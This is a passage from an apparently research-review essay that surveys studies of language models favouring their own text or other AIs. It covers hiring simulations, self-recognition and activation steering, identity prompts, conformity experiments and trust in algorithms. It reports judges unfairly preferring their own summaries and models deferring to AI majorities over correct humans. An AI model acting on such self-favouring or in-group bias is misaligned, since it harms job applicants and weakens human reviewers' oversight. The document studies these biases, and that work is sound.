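Xu, Li and Jiang ran a larger test in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025, revised June 2026), using 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each read a CV without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. Each model then compared its summary with the applicant's and chose the stronger candidate.

The researchers measured bias as the probability of choosing the model's own text minus the probability of choosing the other. If a model chooses its own text with probability *p*, this comes to

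*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so a bias of 82% means that the model chooses its own summary 91% of the time. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%.

Xu and colleagues then controlled for quality in two ways. They used a regression to adjust for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the CV. The five largest models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%, while the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 showed about zero. They also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing the source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries over the applicants', even when the human judges thought the applicant's was better.

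The human judgements are the stronger evidence, because the regression can't fully adjust for which facts a summary contains. In one example, the applicant wrote that they wanted a customer service job and were outgoing and analytical. GPT-4o's version includes a degree, two languages, several previous jobs and a record of satisfied customers. The judging model saw only the summaries, so it had good reason to choose the second. To reduce this problem, the researchers also had models polish the applicants' own summaries instead of writing new ones. The preference was generally weaker but persisted in most models. However, the models were told to improve clarity and wording, so some polished versions may have deserved to win.

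Models were much less consistent when they compared their own summaries with another model's. Before the quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 39%. With the regression controls, DeepSeek's preference fell to 12% and GPT-4o still favoured DeepSeek's summaries. Compared with the human judgements, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

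To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the judging model's. The model picked four of the ten CVs, so an unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. These figures apply to applicants who use the same model as the employer, but applicants who use a different one might also benefit, since GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries even more than its own.

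### Four possible causes

At least four things could make a model favour AI text, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| AI text is better | Have people judge the texts blind, or replace the model's own text with another model's text of equal quality |
| The model finds AI text more predictable | Compare texts that it finds equally predictable |
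| The model recognises its own text | Change how well it recognises its text, remove the style, or swap the authors' labels |
| The model is loyal to AIs | Compare other AIs' text with human text of equal quality and predictability |

If a model prefers AI-written text, that preference could be group identification only if it comes from loyalty to AIs. A preference for predictable wording would still be in-group bias, but it wouldn't require the model to have a concept of AIs as a group.

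If models prefer AI-written text because they recognise it as their own, they should prefer their own text to another model's, which loyalty to AIs would give them no reason to do. Self-recognition is therefore a hard way to explain GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries, unless GPT-4o mistook them for its own.

### The first evidence for self-recognition

The self-recognition account comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time.

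The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or judging length. The researchers also checked whether the newly trained models wrote better summaries, and found no general preference for their summaries over those of the original models.

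Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The model was trained to pick its own summary from a pair, and it may have kept doing so out of habit when the preference question also asked it to pick one from a pair. The measurements were also noisy. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time and GPT-4 25%.

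A simpler experiment labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference to their choices on the other set, or to Llama 2's choices on either set.

Xu and colleagues also use self-recognition to explain two remedies they tried. In one, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the CV and to focus on the quality of the content. This cut Llama 3.3's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. The instruction might work by suppressing recognition, but it could also make a model pay less attention to style without involving recognition.

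The other remedy was a majority vote between the judge and two small models with little self-preference, which cut GPT-4o's bias to 30%. Most of this drop is arithmetic. If the small models voted at random, they would both choose GPT-4o's summary a quarter of the time and split half of the time, which leaves GPT-4o with the deciding vote. The majority would then choose its summary with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*, for a bias of

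2(0.25 + 0.5*p*) − 1 = *p* − 0.5

which is exactly half the original 2*p* − 1. Two coins would therefore have cut the bias from 82% to 41%, so the success of the remedy is little evidence about its cause.

### A fairer comparison for wrong answers

A model is right to prefer its own answers when they are better than its rivals' answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with verifiable answers. It found that stronger models favoured themselves more, but that much of this preference was correct. A harmful preference remained, mainly on questions the judging model had got wrong.

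Even this remainder may have little to do with the self. A model that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to judge the solutions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with one from another model that had also failed. They defined self-preference as the difference:

self-preference = P(judge votes for its own bad answer) − P(judge votes for another model's bad answer)

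For example, when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had given the worse answer to an everyday instruction, it voted for its own answer 37.6% of the time. It voted for other models' worse answers 32.7% of the time, so self-preference could explain only the remaining 4.9 percentage points.

Across 37,448 comparisons, which included reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After correcting for this uncertainty, half of the results that had suggested self-preference were no longer statistically significant. The effect reversed on the news summaries, which were the original evidence for the self-recognition account. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's, although the test covered only 163 summaries.

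The remaining 10.4% is spread unevenly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference in the Qwen 2.5 family rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-weight model to 19.3 in the 72-billion one. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that models may favour a style of argument they learned in later training. They also found that asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the bias, and increased it in some Qwen models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had reported, by contrast, that reasoning helped.

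This method can't detect loyalty to AIs in general, because the substitute answer also comes from an AI. If a model favoured all AI text over human text, subtracting one AI's result from another's would cancel out that preference.

### Is familiar wording enough?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour text that they find familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

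perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens it considered likely.

The researchers first compared eight models' judgements with people's on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time, a difference of 52 points. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred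 its own answer.

They then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Most of the models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. At the same perplexity, most of these models were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own, as the familiarity account predicts and the self-recognition account does not. But they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, and most of the others were weak even by 2024 standards.

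Familiarity could also explain the results on products and CVs. Models learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways to be assistants, so one model's prose is probably fairly predictable to another. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the judgments of neutral models and likewise found that it depends on the style of the answers and on the judge's later training data.

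A more recent test, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Judges checked answers against a list of criteria, and self-preference was measured as a ratio, where a value above 1 means that a judge favours itself. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. On programming tasks it reached 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own. This supports the self-recognition account, but the answers a model recognises may also be especially typical of its style, so the judge could be favouring the style.

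### Judging work that has no style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose existing sentences instead of writing their own. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as events, settings and character traits, from a fixed list of 200. Because the sentences were already written, a model's selections reflected its preferences but not its writing style. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

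The models then rated all 300 selections on a scale from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost every selection the same score. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

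So the models did not favour work that matched their own taste. It is less clear whether they would have favoured work they recognised, because they may not have been able to identify their own selections, even though the classifier could.

To test how a model scores selections it is told are its own, Chae and colleagues labelled selections as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. They used pairs of selections that the judge had rated almost equally in the blind test. The average score was about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other, no matter who had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label.

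This is good evidence that telling a model "this is yours" changes its judgement even when the content stays the same. It isn't evidence of loyalty to AIs, because the label that lowered the scores also named a language model. Studies that label sources as human or AI test for that loyalty more directly.

### Telling a model that it is another model

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) also separated identity from style, by changing which model they told the judge it was. They ran 72 experiments on eight models. Most of the experiments used the word-association test that Bai and colleagues had used for stereotypes, but with pairs of names such as "GPT" and "Gemini".

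In their public chat versions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired their own names with good words and their rivals' names with bad words 87% to 98% of the time. But GPT-4o showed no preference when used through OpenAI's API, where the figure was 51% to 53%. The chat version includes a hidden instruction that tells the model it is ChatGPT. Without that instruction, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered "Claude 2.0".

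The researchers could therefore assign an identity with one sentence. This table shows how often two models' pairings favoured their true name.

| Model and rival | Told the truth | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude | 90% | 12% |

The preference followed the assigned identity almost completely, except that it nearly disappeared when Gemini was told it was GPT. It also extended to the companies: GPT-4o's pairings favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when it was told it was ChatGPT, and 10% when it was told it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for the companies' chief executives. Even when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman, though by less than when told it was Gemini.

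The identity assigned to a model also affected its decisions. In one experiment, a supposed hospital representative asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. It therefore favoured GPT by 0.15 points in the first case and Gemini by 0.55 in the second, a shift of 0.70 points from changing one sentence. In 20 of 24 such tests, which also involved job applicants and security software, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity.

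Lehr and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. Mentioning a name might be enough to make it seem more positive, but telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not raise its preference for GPT, and often strengthened its preference for the rival. The models might also have been role-playing to please the user. The researchers reasoned that in that case the models would also follow an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased, but that instruction hardly reduced the bias.

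This evidence doesn't rule out a persona. Developers' own hidden instructions also begin with sentences like "You are Gemini", so a model may treat that sentence as a fact about its character and "be unbiased" as advice to that character. People don't stop being biased when told to be unbiased either. GPT-4o's preference for a particular name also disappeared when it had no assigned identity, which we would expect if the prompt had created a persona.

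Even when the prompt assigned no identity, both models paired good words with "me" and "myself" and bad words with "them". Text mimicry could explain this, because people mostly write positively about themselves, and Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in sentences beginning "We are". The models may have a stable association between "me" and "good", while the prompt determines who "me" refers to. That is some evidence for a lasting attitude to the self, but not to any particular group. It also gives no reason to expect ChatGPT to favour Claude, since the experiments set one AI against another.

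### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for self-recognition in a model's activations. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this small Llama model could distinguish its own text from human text, even after they controlled for length. The base model could barely do so, if at all. They also found a direction in the instruction-tuned model's activations linked to recognition. By shifting the activations either way along it, they could make the model claim or deny having written a text.

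Perplexity predicted these claims poorly, which seems to conflict with the familiarity account. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two, arguing that models have at least two kinds of self-recognition that work differently.

One kind appears in how certain a model is about the next token. The researchers measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

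which is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. They had five instruction-tuned models read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show it.

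Both the underlying model and the character it plays seem to matter. When all five models wrote and read as pirates, each still had the lowest entropy on its own pirate text. But a model's entropy rose when it wrote under one persona and read under another, and it was lowest of all when the default assistant read its own answers.

To look for a cause, G. and Lindsey found activations that track surprise, meaning how unlikely the model had considered the latest token. Pushing these activations towards high surprise made the model less certain about what came next, and pushing them towards low surprise made it more certain. So part of this recognition may be close to familiarity and require no concept of a self. The model becomes more confident as the text keeps matching its predictions.

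The other kind appears when someone asks the model about its own writing. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food", but wrote the first words of its answer themselves, for example "Haggis is". They then asked whether anyone had inserted those words, and the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had, depending on the subject.

The researchers next replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, but left the activations for the answer unchanged. The inserted words then matched what the model was apparently going to write, and the probability fell below 1% on four of the five subjects and to 16% on the other. The reverse change made the model deny writing openings that it had written. Both changes worked even when the researchers made them after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict.

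They then split the effect of this change into the part along the directions for surprise and entropy, and the rest. The rest had the full effect on the verdict, and the first part had none. When asked, the model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with what it had intended to write, without using the mechanism that makes it more certain on its own text.

### Would a representation of the self show identification?

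An internal representation of "text I wrote" shows that a model can tell its own text from other text. A preference could depend on that ability, but the representation doesn't show that the model has one. Neither of these internal findings settles the question, because the interventions changed the models' certainty and their claims of authorship, but nobody in these experiments measured whether they also changed the models' opinion of a text's quality.

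An experiment could test this by pushing a model's activations along the self-recognition direction while it rates a human-written summary. If the model labels the summary as its own and rates it higher, recognition probably contributes to self-preference. If it labels the summary as its own but the rating stays the same, recognition is unlikely to be the cause. The experiment would also need to push the activations by the same amount along random directions, because any large disturbance can change a rating.

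Even a clear positive result would apply only to the model's own text. To show group identification, the representation would also have to cover other AIs, distinguish them from people when writing style gives no clue, and affect choices unrelated to judging prose, such as whom to trust or help. A representation that responded to Claude's text and GPT's text alike might represent AIs as a group, or just the tidy, fluent prose that both tend to write. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by showing the model a clumsy text by an AI and a polished one by a person.

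## Do models side with other AIs against humans when told who is who?

A researcher can separate a preference for AIs from a preference for AI-written text by keeping the content the same and changing only the label. One prompt attributes an answer to "a human participant", and another attributes the same answer to "an AI assistant". A model that identifies with AIs as a group should trust, follow or reward the source more when it is labeled as an AI.

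### Following a wrong majority

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Everyone else in the room was working for him, and on some rounds they all gave the same, obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with it on about 32% of those rounds. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shani and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) adapted this experiment for language models and varied who the other participants were.

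The researchers tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a text version of the line test and multiple-choice questions in science and logic. Each model first answered a question alone. If the answer was right, the researchers asked again in a new conversation, where seven other participants had all chosen the same wrong option without giving reasons. They measured conformity as the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to the majority's wrong answer.

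Conformity was 13.3% when the participants had no labels. In the other versions, the prompt divided the participants into two groups and told the model which one it belonged to.

| Groups in the prompt | Model's own group gave the wrong answer | Other group gave the wrong answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
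| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |

Models followed AI assistants more than unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less than unlabelled participants, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between AIs and humans is clearer, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 7.8 points. So these models did side with AIs against humans, though on most questions they kept their own answer whoever disagreed.

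The gap between AIs and humans was less than half the gap between the arbitrary labels Blue and Green. If the models had a lasting identification with AIs, the AI-human gap should have been the larger one. The models also followed seven humans more often than seven GPT models.

Self-categorization theory could explain the GPT result, because it holds that the group people identify with depends on whom they are compared with. A Llama model might categorize itself as an AI when compared with humans and as a Llama when compared with GPT. But the prompt sets up the comparison, so a prompted persona would explain this shift equally well. The prompt also described the AI assistants as "like you", so the model didn't have to work out which participants it resembled.

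The effect is much larger in people. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) ran Asch's test with confederates from the participant's own group or another one. According to Soffer and colleagues, conformity was 58% with the in-group and 8% with the out-group, a gap of 50 points. They compare both figures with a neutral baseline of 32%, but they give the same figure for Asch's own experiment, so the gap between the two groups is the safer comparison.

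Those participants answered in public. Abrams and colleagues found that when people answered privately, the in-group influenced them less and the out-group more, so part of the human effect depends on whether others hear the answer. The prompt in the experiment on models did not specify whether the other participants would see the answer. Adding that information would help show whether a model trusts AI peers or acts out agreement with them.

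### One correct answer, and time to reason

In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when a single confederate gave the right answer. With unlabelled participants, such an ally made no clear difference to the models' average conformity, which went from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, while some of the smaller ones conformed more.

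Conformity rose from 17.4% with no ally to 20.0% when one human was right and six AI assistants were wrong. When the lone correct participant was another AI, conformity was 16.9%, about the same as with no ally. Soffer and colleagues warn that a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a change could push an AI agent further towards approval.

This warning rests on a small effect, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 5.0 points. The effect is also not specific to humans. A correct Green participant raised conformity to a wrong Blue majority by 6.1 points, and a correct GPT model raised conformity to the tested model's own family by 5.2 points. A dissenting outsider may simply draw attention to the division between the groups. In the opposite case, where one AI was right and six humans were wrong, conformity fell from 11.8% to 10.2%, which could be chance. A model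 that favored other AIs would have had good reason to side with this one, since it was also correct.

The researchers then told the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity to unlabelled participants halved, to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with participants labelled as AIs and 7.4% with those labelled as humans, a gap of 0.8 points that could be due to chance. Lower overall conformity explains only part of the smaller gap, because the gap also fell as a share of the unlabelled rate, from 42% to about 11%.

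The other divisions persisted with reasoning. Models still followed Blue over Green by 3.2 points and their own family over GPT by 3.3, and both differences were statistically clear. A correct human now slightly reduced conformity to the AI majority, from 8.1% to 6.9%. So reasoning removed only the division that corresponds to "AIs against humans". This matters for predicting how current systems behave, because the leading models usually reason before they act, and they are far more capable than any of the 12 tested here.

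### Dividing points with humans

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, measured favouritism by allocation rather than agreement. They had 64 agents running GPT-4o mini divide points between two others. Each agent chose a split from 13 columns. Column 7 gave both recipients the same amount, and lower columns gave more to the member of the agent's own group and less to the outsider.

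The three sets of payoffs differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the in-group member gained. In one setting both groups consisted of agents, and in the other the agents learned that everyone in the other group was human. The third column lists the points from the payoff column nearest the average choice.

| Outsider's loss per point gained | Average column, other group agents | Points for in-group member and outsider | Average column, other group human |
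|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 4 and −5 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 15 and 9 | 6.72 |
| ½ | 2.84 | 11 and −10 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice stayed close to column 7. The agents therefore strongly favoured their own group over other agents but showed no detectable favouritism when the outsiders were human. If GPT-4o mini counted AIs as "us", the setting with human outsiders should have produced the most favouritism, because it was the only one where the group boundary separated AIs from people.

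Wang and colleagues propose that two tendencies are at work, text mimicry and a learned norm of treating people fairly that takes effect when the model believes a person is involved. That is plausible, but the prompts allow a simpler explanation. They described each agent as a "boarding middle-school student" with a name, a gender and interests, and described the recipients as students too. One agent justified the most lopsided choice available by saying it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A".

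A model playing a schoolchild has little reason to regard humans as outsiders. Telling it that the other group is human may remove the rivalry by replacing a story about two rival school groups with a statement about the experiment. The agents also gave up nothing by favouring their own group, and Chen found that arbitrary labels had the most effect under that condition. A proper test of the AI–human boundary would need a prompt that identifies the agents as AIs and leaves out the school.

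### What models say and what they bet on

People often trust an algorithm's advice less than a person's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models for this bias in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

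They first asked for stated preferences. For each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending a film, each model rated its trust in a relevant human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100. Every model trusted the experts more on average, by 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The models also tended to be most averse to algorithms on the same tasks as people are.

The next experiment measured revealed preferences. Each model saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the better one in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would bet on each about equally often. The models chose the algorithm 70% of the time when predicting students' performance. Even for heart disease, where the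 preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and gave no preference in the rest.

It might look as though the models praised humans in public and backed machines when money was at stake. But the models that reversed themselves most were also bad at reading the evidence. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, most of the bias in the bets was gone. Their regressions imply roughly these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

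| Models | Expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | more than 99% |

A reasonable belief that algorithms are usually better can't justify the smaller models' bets in 2024. Suppose a model knows that one predictor is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which, and that the expert got nine cases right and the algorithm five. The evidence favours the expert by

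(0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.5¹⁰ × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) = (0.9 / 0.1)⁴ = 6,561

to one. Only an absurdly strong prior belief in algorithms would outweigh that. More likely, the weaker models could not count the hits reliably and fell back on an association between algorithms and accurate prediction. Models that can count have less need of it.

The models' stated preference changed too. In 2026 the average difference in trust was close to zero for most models, and all of them rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. The contrast between what models said and what they chose had therefore slightly reversed within about 18 months, so it is a poor basis for claims about hidden loyalty.

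A language model may not see an algorithm that predicts heart disease as part of its in-group. In a variation on the 2024 ratings, Bo and colleagues replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent", which is much closer to what the models are. Stated trust fell, but it should have risen if the models had counted AIs as "us" when they gave these ratings. The label "expert algorithm" raised trust.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, measured how much a source influences a number and not just a choice. GPT-4 received two predictions, together with each predictor's previous result, and combined them into its own. Some predictions came with a human label, some with a machine-learning label and some with none. The weight of a prediction is the other prediction's distance from GPT-4's answer, divided by the sum of both distances. If the human says 40, the algorithm says 60 and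 GPT-4 answers 52, the human's weight is

|60 − 52| / (|40 − 52| + |60 − 52|) = 8/20 = 40%

and the algorithm's is 60%.

After adjusting for previous errors, the researchers found that predictions labelled as human got 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones, while the machine-learning label made no significant difference. They call this human aversion, but the effect is tiny. In the example, taking two points of weight from the human prediction would move GPT-4's answer from 52 to 52.4.

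Feng and colleagues' figures hardly support their further conclusion that GPT-4 punished the human's errors more severely than the algorithm's. When both predictors made large errors, each extra unit of error reduced the human's weight by 0.29 points and the algorithm's by 0.30. They have better evidence that stated trust is a poor guide to influence. In the same condition, GPT-4 reported about the same trust in all sources but gave the human less weight.

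### Experts, friends and other models

A human expert differs from an algorithm both in being human and in being an expert. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, partly separated the two by including friends with no claim to expertise. Four models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, answered 900 yes-or-no questions about short texts, general reasoning and moral judgements. The models were told that up to nine friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer, which was right half of the time.

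In a second experiment, one person and one LLM disagreed. When the tested model abandoned its original answer, the researchers recorded which source it moved towards.

| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Changes towards the expert, against an LLM | Changes towards the friend, against an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91% | 40% |
| General reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 95% | 38% |
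| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81% | 28% |

Experts had far more influence than LLMs. But nine friends had about as much influence as nine LLMs, and when a single friend disagreed with an LLM, the models that changed their answer chose the LLM's answer more often than the friend's. Being human therefore did not by itself give a source more influence.

The preference for the LLM over the friend is smaller than it appears in the last column, because the models rarely changed their answers. On the short texts, they changed 4.1% of them. Out of 1,000 answers, about 16 moved towards the friend and 25 towards the LLM, a difference of nine. For the moral questions, the same calculation gives a difference of about 42 per 1,000.

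Llama's probabilities show a preference for LLMs over friends that does not always appear in its answers. On the short texts, nine wrong LLMs raised the log odds of the wrong answer by 3.70, and nine wrong friends raised them by 2.31. The difference of 1.39 means that the LLMs multiplied the odds by about four times as much as the friends did, but this was often not enough to change the answer.

### Have models learned to defer to people?

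Training as an assistant could generalise into giving weight to whatever a human says. This would explain why the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* discounted Green participants and GPT models but not humans, and why GPT-4o mini stopped favouring its own group once the outsiders were human. It also fits the 2024 models' higher stated trust in human experts.

Deference to people in general can't be the whole explanation, since models followed seven AIs more than seven humans and sided with an LLM over a friend. Soffer and colleagues point out that training rewards a model for pleasing the person it is answering. Another participant in a study is a third party, and the model isn't rewarded for their approval. Models may therefore defer to users and recognised authorities but only weakly to everyone else.

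Trained deference to people could also hide identification with AIs. Suppose identification alone would create a 12-point gap between AI and human majorities, as the colour labels did, and deference reduced it by about six points. The measured gap would then be close to the observed 5.6 points. A model with weak identification and no deference would give the same result.

All the models in these experiments were instruction-tuned. Comparing one with its base model would help, because only the tuned version has had the training that is supposed to create deference. If the base model, told that it is an AI, discounted humans as heavily as Green participants, that would support the idea that deference was hiding a bias, though that bias could still be text mimicry.

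OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules specify whose instructions a model should follow, and that it should treat the output of tools and subordinate agents as information. According to Soffer and colleagues, the rules don't specify how much weight to give another AI that simply disagrees. They therefore reveal little about what the training aimed at, and a preference for AI peers could be an accident of general training or a result of unpublished training for work in teams of agents.

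### Who are the unlabelled participants?

Another possible reason the human label left conformity about the same is that the models already treated the participants as human. The unlabelled prompt described "participants" in a "study", and in most text such participants are people.

In that case, the unlabelled condition would already include whatever discount the models apply to humans, so a drop in conformity of only 1.4 points when the label is added would not show that the models treat humans as insiders. But the gap between AIs and humans is still much smaller than the gap between Blue and Green, and neither figure depends on the unlabelled condition.

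Feng and colleagues' results raise the same problem in reverse. The machine-learning label made no difference and the human label did, as one would expect if GPT-4 treated unlabelled predictions as coming from an algorithm. Even this is uncertain, because the two weights in each round add up to 100%. Two unlabelled predictions therefore average 50% each however GPT-4 treats them, and any difference from that average depends on how the analysis adjusts for errors. In a direct comparison of the two labels, the human one had a disadvantage of about 1.3 points when both predictors made large errors.

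Researchers could ask the models, in separate conversations, to identify the unlabelled participants. If a model answers "human" for one prompt and "algorithm" for another, it has no neutral baseline that carries over between experiments.

### Following the source that seems more reliable

Beliefs about competence explain more of these results than any other factor. An expert probably knows more than a friend, and a capable AI assistant may well know more science than an unspecified study participant. On this account, a model that follows the AI over the friend and the expert over the AI is ranking its sources by expected accuracy, which doesn't require it to identify with other AIs.

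Soffer and colleagues ran an experiment in which all the participants were AI systems. The prompt gave some of them a safety credential by describing them as safety-aligned or safety-audited. When the prompt described the model itself as lacking the credential, it followed a credentialed majority 18.9% of the time and an uncredentialed majority 11.8% of the time, so apparent reliability influenced it more than shared membership did.

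Membership still mattered, since the model followed the credentialed majority 23.5% of the time when it had the credential too and 18.9% of the time when it didn't. Competence can't explain the colour groups, because nothing about "Green" suggests that a participant is bad at science. It is a possible explanation for the moral questions, but a less obvious one than for questions of fact, because models would have to consider an LLM a better judge of right and wrong than the user's friend.

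People's trust in a group's competence is hard to separate from their identification with that group. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, explains that people may conform because they want approval or because they take others' answers as information. Self-categorization theory adds that people expect members of their own group to provide valid information. Likewise, a model might believe that AIs are more accurate because it counts them as "us", so this belief would not rule out group identification.

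Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving an AI and a human identical track records on the task. A model that responds only to accuracy should follow both equally, one that generally defers to people should prefer the human, and one that identifies with AIs should prefer the AI. The betting experiment comes closest to this test, although its records were unequal and its algorithm was not a language model. The newer models in that experiment mostly followed the better record regardless of the label. Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment would need to add an AI presented as an expert, because its only experts were human.

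Models also treat some human sources very differently from others. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked models how much they agreed with statements attributed to another LLM or to a person of a stated nationality. The models largely agreed with one another when they saw no source. When the author was said to be Chinese, every model agreed less with the statements, especially DeepSeek Reasoner, which was itself developed by a Chinese company.

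## What can be predicted about behaviour toward humans and other AIs?

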